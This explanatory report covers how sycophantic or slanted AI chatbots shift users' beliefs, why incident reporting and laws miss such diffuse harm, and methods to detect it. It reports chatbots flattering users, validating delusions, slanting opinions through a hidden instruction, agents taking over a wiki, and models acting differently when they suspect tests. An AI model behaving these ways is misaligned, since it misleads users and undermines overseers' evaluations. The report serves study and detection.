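Here λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI changes an opinion *x* to *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, which pulls it towards a fixed point ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes.

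Suppose the average opinion is 0.50, the AI pulls towards 0.70, *m* is 0.9 and λ is 0.3. The first round of editing moves the average expressed opinion to 0.52, and reading the edited posts moves the average opinion to 0.514. People then write from their new opinions, and the AI edits their posts again. The average opinion reaches 0.523 after the second round and settles at about 0.538. This final shift is 1.9 times the 0.02 shift from a single edit. If λ were 0.6, the final shift would be only 0.6 times the shift from a single edit, because stubborn people mostly return to their original opinions.

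The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using invented opinions. When Gemma edited the posts of 60% of users, the average opinion on abortion shifted by 8.9 times the effect of a single edit, the largest ratio they found. A ratio can be high simply because the single edit had a tiny effect. The simulated users had no outside source of news, and those who used the AI let it edit every post. The researchers measured the slants in the edited posts, but the amplification is a prediction that nobody has tested on people.

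The same paper shows how one instruction can slant what many people read. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature, ran it on 78 posts about abortion, and found that Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to an instruction that encouraged Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the bias was no longer statistically detectable.

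Grisold and Schneider simulated 50,000 group discussions for *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (October 2026), using language models to play both the people and the chatbot. Each simulated person rated a controversial statement on a five-point scale, heard another person's view and usually a chatbot's, and then rated the statement again. Discussions ran for seven rounds, and each person remembered only the last four exchanges. Some groups had four similar members, and others had seven more varied ones.

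In the mixed groups, a chatbot instructed to disagree changed the average rating by 0.123 points compared with discussions without a chatbot, or by 0.211 points if it also had a profile of the person. A neutral chatbot changed the rating by 0.069 points in mixed groups and 0.123 in groups of similar people. Grisold and Schneider suggest that the neutral chatbot interrupted the tendency of like-minded people to reinforce one another.

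That explanation is plausible, but their measure can't confirm it because it records the size of each change, not its direction. Two runs without any chatbot would also differ slightly by chance, so some of the 0.069 may be noise. A chatbot instructed to agree had less effect than one instructed to disagree. This doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, because the agreeing chatbot could have pushed supporters and opponents further apart by equal amounts without changing the average rating. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people.

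### Fading, repetition and reach

The example of 100 million people assumes that an effect lasts, but how long effects last varies across experiments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had a chatbot argue for a pro-immigration policy. Its effect fell from 0.363 points on a five-point scale to 0.206 (57% of the original) after five weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone a week later. The same study cites earlier research in which the effects of single conversations between supporters of opposing parties had faded by a three-month follow-up.

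Some effects last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that a gain in humility had not detectably declined after 14 days. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect on moral judgements was larger after two weeks than at first, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the increase could be due to chance.

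If 90% of the shift in the example faded, the public would divide 50.2 to 49.8 instead of 52 to 48. About 200,000 people would still have changed sides, but that would matter only in an extremely close vote. The number of strong supporters would rise by about 27,000 instead of 284,000. If 90% of the widening faded, the number of people with strong views would rise by 109,000 instead of 1.13 million.

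Repeated use could offset much of the fading. Suppose everyone has one conversation a month, on different days, and each moves them by 0.05 standard deviations. If 90% of each shift fades steadily over the following month, the average shift on any given day is about 0.022 standard deviations. This average stays the same while people keep using the chatbot, but it would mostly vanish within a month if they stopped.

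The total effect also depends on how many people a message reaches. Chen and colleagues point out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it, whereas participants in experiments are shown it. They estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand. A popular chatbot with a slant would already have an audience, though users would still have to raise the subject. If one person in a hundred discussed rent control with it and shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, fewer than 80,000 of the 100 million would change sides.

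The table compares these possibilities, with strong views again meaning those beyond the original two-standard-deviation lines.

| What happens to the 100 million people | For and against | Change in people with strong views |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 52.0 to 48.0 | 284,000 more for, 257,000 fewer against |
| 90% of that shift fades | 50.2 to 49.8 | 27,000 more for, 27,000 fewer against |
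| The shift recurs monthly and 90% fades each time | 50.9 to 49.1 | 120,000 more for, 115,000 fewer against |
| One person in four shifts by 0.2 standard deviations | 52.0 to 48.0 | 330,000 more for, 221,000 fewer against |
| The spread widens by 5% | 50 to 50 | 1.13 million more across both sides |
| 90% of that widening fades | 50 to 50 | 109,000 more across both sides |

These figures also assume that people with strong views are as easy to persuade as everyone else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points on a 100-point scale among people who started with fairly low agreement, but 3.7 points among those who started with fairly high agreement. People who already agree may have less room to increase their agreement. If the slanted chatbot had no effect on anyone more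 than 1.9 standard deviations in favour, the public would still divide 52 to 48, but there would be no new strong supporters.

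## Why do incident reports miss these harms?

Incident reports miss these harms mainly because the people affected don't know that anything has gone wrong. A report also depends on someone blaming the chatbot, telling an outsider, and describing something that a database or regulator accepts as an incident. Cases drop out at every step, so a count of incidents can stay near zero even when the harm is common.

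### From a harm to a database entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps between a harm and an entry in a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass that record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

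Belief drift rarely gets past the first step. Nora, who came to support rent control over a year of slightly slanted answers, thinks she made up her own mind. She doesn't notice her false belief about her blood pressure tablets at first either, but it could eventually lead to a stroke, which she and her doctors would certainly notice. That case would probably fail at the second step, because the doctors would see a patient who had stopped taking her tablets, as many patients do, and would have no particular reason to ask what a chatbot had told her months earlier.

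A delusion that a chatbot has validated is more likely to be reported, because relatives may notice the change in the person and find the chat logs. But it can still go unrecorded, as in the Danish hospitals mentioned earlier, where doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, also caused a harm that was hard to attribute. It raised the risk of heart attacks, but many users were at an age when heart attacks are common anyway, so a doctor treating one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. The extra cases showed up in a trial that randomly gave patients either the drug or a placebo. Heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common among those given the drug, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. Even so, rofecoxib was an easier case than belief drift, because everyone involved knew that a heart attack had happened, and hospitals record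 heart attacks but not changes of opinion.

The last two steps favour dramatic events. The AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, relies on volunteers who mostly submit news articles. A larger monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects news stories automatically. Both are most likely to include sudden, novel and obviously AI-related harms to people who speak English and complain publicly, and least likely to include harms that are slow, subtle and widely spread.

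### Who notices sycophancy

Some users do notice when a chatbot is flattering them. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers read them for themes and found four main ways users detected sycophancy.

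- **Stock praise:** replies kept opening with words such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic".
- **Their own knowledge:** one user proposed business ideas that they knew to be bad, and ChatGPT approved of them all.
- **Other sources:** users compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, web searches, books or earlier versions of ChatGPT.
- **Inconsistency:** ChatGPT changed its position when they asked the same question in a different way.

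These methods are less useful against diffuse harms. Praise is the easiest sign to spot, but in the experiments described earlier, one-sided facts changed people's views more than praise did. Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer can't check the reply against her own knowledge. Comparing chatbots gives only partial protection, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

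The study can't show how many users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for posts about it. Reddit's users are also younger and more comfortable with technology than the general public. Most participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* failed to notice sycophancy.

People who notice sycophancy don't necessarily report it either. The Reddit users wrote custom instructions, skipped the compliments, switched to a different chatbot or stopped confiding in ChatGPT. Some liked the behaviour. By the researchers' rough keyword counts, 9.96% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.46% expressed serious concern. Public complaints did expose the flattery in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, but it was unusually blatant.

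*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and argues that finding them then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. This leaves nobody to report belief drift.

### What a count measures

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up three things: how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. As an equation:

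reports = exposure × harm rate × chance of reporting

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and gives 1% of them, or one million people, a false belief that matters. If people notice one in 100 of these cases, blame the chatbot for one in 100 of those they notice, and record one in 100 of those they blame on it in a database, each case has a one-in-a-million chance of being reported. The expected number of reports is therefore one.

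By comparison, a brake fault that affects one car in 10,000 in a fleet of a million harms 100 people. If one driver in ten reports it, the regulator can expect ten reports. That is ten times as many reports as the chatbot generates, although the chatbot has harmed a million people.

Counts this small are also nearly useless for spotting trends. If reports arrive independently, a year with one expected report will have none about 37% of the time. If the harm rate doubled the next year, the count would still have about a 39% chance of staying the same or falling.

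Publicity can affect the number of reports much more than changes in the harm do. Suppose newspapers cover a lawsuit against the company, and harmed people become ten times as likely to recognise and report the harm. If the harm rate stays the same, the expected number of reports rises from one to ten. If the company has meanwhile halved the harm rate, the expected number still rises to five. Anyone who assumed a constant chance of reporting would conclude that the harm rate had risen fivefold, when it had halved.

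A Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study shows how publicity can do this. ChatGPT's praise had convinced this person that a project would succeed. They lost that confidence and gave up the project after many other people had recognised the chatbot's people-pleasing. If they had then reported a harm, the report would have reflected the public discussion as well as the original flattery.

The equation leaves out reports that are mistaken or that describe something other than a single harm. A count of self-harm cases shows that such reports can matter a great deal.

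### How two harms became more than 10,000

Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone counting AI harms should first write a precise question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" They call this format SORT, after its four parts. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how fast each has grown.

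The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by an estimate pieced together from partial sources, and then a range from experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst should give no estimate.

The researchers' main example is the number of conversations per year in which someone in the United States seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate how many harms each one represented. The model found two entries for 2024, representing an estimated two harms, and 12 entries for 2025, representing an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

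The number of known victims had not risen anything like 5,000-fold. Both 2024 entries described individual suicides. In 2025, six entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad responses, and three were broader stories. Two of the broader stories account for the jump. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide.

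OpenAI's statement mainly described how many people were at risk, which is closer to exposure than to harm. It entered the database because OpenAI measured the problem and published the result. If the company had kept its figures private, the 2025 count would have been far lower, even though its chatbot would have behaved the same way.

The OECD's monitor had a similar problem. It contained eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and broader stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

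Mengesha and colleagues combined several public figures to estimate the real trend. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published test results showing that newer models respond better. The researchers assumed that other chatbots and their users were similar, and scaled these figures by the number of Americans using chatbots.

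| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the total number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. The researchers call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is growing but each use is becoming safer. Allowing for rough margins of error, they gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" (in which the risk per conversation is also rising) 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%.

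The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's test results came from deliberately challenging conversations. The trend is more reliable, since an error that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. The estimates also suggest that a one-in-a-million chance of reporting was realistic. Two database cases out of 2.4 million is slightly below that rate, and six out of 4 million is slightly above it. The comparison is loose, because most of the 2.4 million chatbot replies led to no known injury, while most of the database cases involved one.

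### Asking the same question about belief drift

A SORT question about belief drift might be: "Among US adults who discuss politics with a chatbot every week, how many per calendar year move at least five points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's slant without evidence that justifies the change?"

Surveys could estimate exposure reasonably well, but harm is much harder to estimate. The five-point threshold is arbitrary, because drift is gradual and has no natural point at which it becomes an event. An analyst would also have to know what each person would have believed without the chatbot, and whether good evidence had changed their mind.

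No authoritative source records any of this, and incident databases can't provide a useful minimum because people don't report drift. The experiments described earlier don't make up for the missing data, since they mostly tested deliberately slanted chatbots over short periods. In the example of Nora's monthly conversations about rent control, her views could shift over a year by about 1.7 points if each conversation's effect kept fading, or 5.4 if the fading stopped. If every user were like her and harm were defined as a shift of at least five points, the estimated share of users harmed would be zero in the first case and 100% in the second.

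Experts would struggle to narrow this range, since most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed were wrong about even the direction of an ordinary chatbot's effect. The analyst should therefore abstain under Mengesha and colleagues' rules. Abstaining means that nobody can currently say how large the harm is, even to within a factor of 100, not that the harm is small.

The other two forms of harm are easier to study by looking at the chatbot's replies instead of their consequences. A company could search its logs for conversations in which users plan to stop a prescribed medicine, and count how often the chatbot agrees. For delusions, Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude already provides a rate for one week. Finding a trend would require a second measurement by the same method. Neither count would measure how many people were harmed.

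### What the law counts as an incident

Of the three main laws on reporting AI incidents, the European Union's AI Act defines an incident most broadly. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

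Companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. A recent amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, until at least December 2027.

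Some epistemic harms could be reportable once they make someone seriously ill. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a 15-day deadline for reporting serious harm to health, "mental or physical", so a psychotic episode that a chatbot helped cause would probably count. Nora's stroke would probably count too if someone traced it to the chatbot's advice, but her mistaken belief alone would not.

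Belief drift fits none of the four categories well. The closest is the one on fundamental rights, because the Act also bans certain manipulative or deceptive techniques, but that ban would be hard to apply to a slight, unintended slant.

California's SB 53 is much narrower. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers of the most advanced models must report, normally within 15 days:

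- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four categories but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

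None of the three forms of epistemic harm meets either state's definition. A suicide at the end of a delusional spiral would not normally qualify, because the developer had not lost control of the model in the usual sense. The deception category covers models that deceive their developers, not their users. And if a chatbot made thousands of people ill one at a time, there would be no single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count the harm when one model affects many people.

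| What happens | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Nora wrongly believes she can stop her tablets | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| She stops them and has a stroke | Probably reportable if someone establishes the link | Not reportable |
| A chatbot's support for a delusion contributes to serious mental illness | Probably reportable if someone establishes the link | Not reportable |
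| Many people's political views drift | Very unlikely to be reportable | Not reportable |

Companies can report more than the law requires. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its AI agents took over a dormant German wiki. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the takeover met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Hennis also notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for companies to consider near misses when they assess risks. The wiki takeover was a visible event that outsiders could date and describe, but a near miss in belief drift would be as hard to identify as the drift itself.

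Members of the public in the two states can also report incidents, but they would have to show that the event met the same narrow definition. Outsiders will also learn little from the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and the state will start publishing summaries in 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also exempts New York's reports from disclosure, with anonymised summaries from 2028.

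A different New York law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reports that it prohibits companion chatbots from using flattery with anyone under 18. According to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, companies must apply the restrictions to any user they haven't confirmed to be an adult, and violations can cost up to $25,000 each. Because the law prohibits the behaviour itself, the state doesn't have to wait for an injury. The state must set up a website for complaints, but users who enjoy the flattery are unlikely to complain, so enforcement may depend on officials testing the chatbots.

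## What could detect these harms?

A randomised trial that measures people's beliefs is the most direct way to find out whether a chatbot makes those beliefs less accurate. But trials are slow, and researchers can only use them to test for harms they have already thought of. Companies therefore also need cheaper methods to identify what to investigate. They can test a model before release, run classifiers on real conversations, survey the same users repeatedly, or collect reports from individuals. A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, often a language model with written grading instructions.

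| Method | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests before release | How a model answers prepared or simulated messages | Situations the testers didn't think of, and any effect on users |
| Classifiers on real conversations | How often replies in actual use look sycophantic | What users believed before and afterwards |
| Randomised comparisons that measure beliefs | Whether one version leaves people less accurate or more overconfident than another | Harm that both versions cause equally |
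| Repeated surveys of the same users | How opinions and confidence change over months | Whether the chatbot caused the change |
| Structured individual reports | Problems that users or relatives notice, including unexpected ones | Harm that nobody notices |

### Tests before release

Testing a model on prepared messages, usually with another model grading the replies, is cheap and can catch a fault before it reaches users.

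GPT-5 offers some evidence that such tests can predict real behaviour. Its sycophancy score on prepared messages fell by 64%, close to the falls that OpenAI then measured among real users. A version that reasons before answering did slightly better on the same messages, scoring 0.040 against the main model's 0.052. A June 2026 Hindustan Times article, *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, describes the scores as a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%, but OpenAI published them as measures of the level of sycophancy, not as shares of replies.

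Tests that use prepared messages can't show how a conversation develops, because the user's next message is the same whatever the model replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, describes tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply in a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. However, the grader checks whether replies break safety policies, and a reply can flatter someone without breaking any. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The tests can therefore rank the two models but can't show how many users either one affects.

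Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content, using messages that resembled real traffic and had identifying details removed. The company could score the model's replies to those messages for sycophancy too. Test results can still differ from results in live use. In its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said it would investigate disparities between its offline evaluations and its experiments with real users.

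A sycophancy test also needs cases in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that disagreed with everyone would pass. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that measured only flattery would have missed that increase.

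Training a model against a sycophancy score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, makes its later test scores harder to trust. One safeguard is to write new tests after training has finished. OpenAI did this for some of its tests of whether GPT-6 Astra respects restrictions, and the same approach would suit sycophancy tests.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is franker when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how frank it is in everyday use.

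### Classifiers on real conversations

Running a classifier on real conversations avoids the artificiality of a test. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from about 639,000 different users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude had been willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly.

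Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, but at that rate they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Developers can use these breakdowns to see what to fix, which they couldn't do with a single overall score.

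Anthropic used the results to train its next models. It wrote artificial conversations about relationships that reproduced the ways users push back. Claude gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. To check the result, the company took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new models the first part as if the earlier replies were their own, and graded what they wrote next. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says Opus 4.8 reduced sycophancy further.

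The halving is good evidence of progress on difficult conversations, but it doesn't measure live use. Anthropic notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the newer model, since any that came from Opus 4.6 were ones in which that model had already failed.

Classifier errors complicate comparisons between models. If a model is sycophantic in 10% of conversations, and a classifier catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the measured rate will be 8% + 2.7% = 10.7%. If the next model is sycophantic half as often, the measured rate will fall to about 6.9%, which understates the improvement. But if the next model is just as sycophantic as the first and flatters more subtly, so that the classifier catches only 40% of cases, the measured rate will be 4% + 2.7% = 6.7%. A company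 that saw only the measured rates could not tell whether sycophancy had halved or had become harder to detect.

To tell them apart, people would have to check a sample of each model's conversations by hand, which raises a privacy problem. Anthropic's researchers manually checked only a small number of grades, using conversations that users had agreed to share by pressing a feedback button. These users are not a random sample, so the classifier's error rate could be different in other users' conversations. Asking randomly chosen users for permission to review one conversation would give a better estimate, though people with the most sensitive conversations would probably refuse most often.

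Even a perfect classifier couldn't show whether Claude had changed users' minds or whom they would have asked instead. Anthropic suggests finding out by interviewing users after they receive guidance.

### Detecting sycophancy from a single reply

An outside auditor or a browser extension might see only one reply at a time. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether one reply is enough to detect a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which a model reverses its position because the user has stated the opposite preference.

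To find examples of sycophancy, researchers asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad. They asked each question 30 times and kept it only if the model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then started a new conversation, stated a preference opposite to the model's verdict without arguing for it, and asked again. If the model switched sides, they labelled the reply sycophantic. This produced 290,460 labelled replies. The models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of replies, and more capable models generally did so less.

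The researchers then trained detectors that received only the reply, without the user's message or the model's name. They measured success as the probability that a detector would rank a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector averaged 70%. On replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the study, all the detectors did little better than guessing. Language models that classified the replies without special training also did poorly.

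Detectors have particular difficulty with new models. One type of detector, trained on a single family of models, scored 66.7% on average within that family and 59.5% on others. Training on nine openly available models together raised the score on GPT models to 79%. But the best detector trained on GPT's own replies scored only 65%, so the two tests were probably not equally hard.

These results are modest because a reply that calls a choice "good" can use the same words whether the model already held that view or adopted it to please the user. The detector has to rely on traces of style, and a model may leave very few. Jiang and colleagues also told the models not to mention the user's preference. This stopped the detectors from using obvious clues, but it made the replies less like those in real conversations, where a phrase such as "your instinct is right" might reveal the flattery.

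The method used to label replies may be more useful to a company than the detectors. The company could take a real question, remove the user's stated opinion, generate several new replies and see whether the advice changes. This takes extra computing, so it would suit a sample of conversations better than all of them. The results also need careful interpretation when the question is about a personal choice. Someone's preference for working at night is a reason to think night work would suit them, so advice that depends on that preference might be good advice. Reversals were most common on education (39%) and much rarer on the environment (7%), and legitimate deference to personal taste could explain part of that difference.

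### Surveying the same users repeatedly

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about their beliefs, which classifiers and detectors don't observe. If they survey the same people repeatedly, they can also see whether each person's opinions have moved, even when the average stays the same.

A company might ask users about a topic such as rent control every two months and, with their permission, link the answers to their conversations. If a user moved towards the chatbot's slant after discussing housing with it, the chatbot could have influenced her, but a rent increase in her town could also explain the change. Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differ in other ways, as they did in the 2025 research on ChatGPT users' wellbeing.

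A sudden change in the chatbot makes the comparison more informative. Suppose a company releases an update, and over the next six months its users move three points towards rent control while users of a rival chatbot move two. If both groups would otherwise have moved equally, the update accounts for one point. That assumption is hard to check because some other event could have affected the groups differently. The company could remove most of the doubt by running a randomized trial, in which randomly chosen users get the update first.

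### How many people a trial needs

In a trial, random assignment makes the groups alike on average, apart from the version of the chatbot they use. The groups must be large enough for a real effect to stand out from chance differences between people.

Suppose *n* people use each version and then take the same test. Chance alone will make the groups' average scores differ, typically by √(2/*n*) standard deviations. This typical difference is the standard error. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers treat a difference as real if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance 5% of the time. A trial has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of a given size 80% of the time. For that, the effect must be another 0.84 standard errors above the 1.96 threshold, or 2.8 in total. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

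*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16/*d*²

| Effect size (*d*) | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 80,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, so academic experiments can easily miss effects that would matter across a whole population. The three-week trial of personal advice described earlier had 1,364 people in four groups. If the groups were equal, it had 80% power only for effects of about *d* = 0.22 or more. It could not have ruled out a shift of 0.05, which in the earlier example was enough to change the minds of nearly two million people in a population of 100 million. A trial of 80,000 people would involve about one in 11,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

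A trial needs many more people if most participants never discuss the subject being tested. Suppose a version shifts beliefs by *d* = 0.2 in the one person in ten who asks about medicine, and not at all in the others. The average effect is then about 0.02, and a trial of all users would need 40,000 people per group. If the company instead chose people who had asked about medicine before the trial began and were likely to do so again, 400 per group might be enough.

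Measuring beliefs at the start also helps, because the analysis can then adjust for differences that existed before the trial. If people's scores before and after the trial correlate at 0.7, the trial needs only 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 3,300 per group instead of 6,400.

Dropout, by contrast, increases the number of people needed. If 30% leave before the final test, the company must start with about 9,100 per group to finish with 6,400. Uneven dropout is more serious, because recruiting more people doesn't correct it. Suppose two versions are equally good, but one is less flattering and an extra 2% of its users leave. If those users would have scored one standard deviation below average, the average of the remaining users rises by about 0.02 standard deviations. The trial would show a false benefit as large as the smallest effect in the table. Researchers should therefore try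 to test everyone they assigned, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.

One way repeated testing can mislead is by changing the people who take the tests. A participant who is asked about blood pressure tablets may become curious and look up the answer before the next round. This happens in both groups, so the comparison remains fair, but it could hide a difference between them. Using new questions of similar difficulty in each round reduces the problem.

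Researchers who check their results repeatedly or measure many outcomes are also more likely to find a significant difference by chance. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as they see a significant difference, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes once each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed. They can avoid this by choosing the main outcome in advance and setting a stricter threshold for early checks.

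### A trial a company could run

A company that already runs A/B tests could also measure what users believe. In April 2025, OpenAI's A/B tests showed that users liked the sycophantic update, but the tests did not check whether those users' beliefs were accurate.

1. The company invites randomly chosen users to take part. It explains that they may get different versions of the chatbot, that researchers will ask them questions over several months, and that they can leave at any time.
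2. Participants judge a set of statements, some true and some false, and say how likely each one is to be true. They also give their opinions on a few disputed subjects.
3. The company randomly assigns each person either the current version or a less sycophantic one, and keeps both versions unchanged for two months. Memory stays on if the person normally uses it.
4. Participants use the chatbot as usual. From time to time, researchers also ask them to discuss one of the test subjects with it, so that enough relevant conversations take place.
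5. Researchers test everyone at the end of the two months and again three months later. They then tell participants which version they had and correct any false beliefs the test has revealed.

Confidence ratings matter because sycophancy can make people surer without changing which answer they favour. A simple score that reflects both confidence and correctness is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a statement and its truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks a false statement is 60% likely to be true scores 0.6² = 0.36, and someone who thinks it is 95% likely scores about 0.90. Researchers should also report how many people became nearly certain of something false, since the average could hide a small group whose beliefs became much less accurate.

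If participants returned to the standard version after the first two months, the follow-up after three months would measure how much of the original effect remained. If they kept their assigned versions, it would show whether effects build up with use. A large trial could do both by dividing each group in half.

Choosing the questions is harder. A company that writes its own questions and answers may avoid subjects on which its chatbot does badly, and experts disagree about many of the subjects people discuss. One solution is to have specialists with opposing views agree on the questions and answers beforehand. Another is to ask about things that won't be known until after the test, such as next quarter's inflation rate. Nobody can dispute the answer once it is published, and a developer can't have trained the chatbot on it. But the accuracy of a forecast depends partly on luck, so researchers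 would need many forecasts.

For questions of value, such as whether rent control is fair, a trial can show that one version of a chatbot moves people further in favour than another, but not which version distorts their judgement. Researchers could still test whether people know the relevant facts and can describe the opposing case accurately. If one version made people more supportive of rent control and worse at both tasks, that would be a reason for concern whatever the right policy is.

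A comparison of two versions also misses any harm they have in common. If both lean equally towards rent control, the groups will end up with the same opinions. To detect a shared slant, the trial would need a third group that read about the subject elsewhere or didn't discuss it at all.

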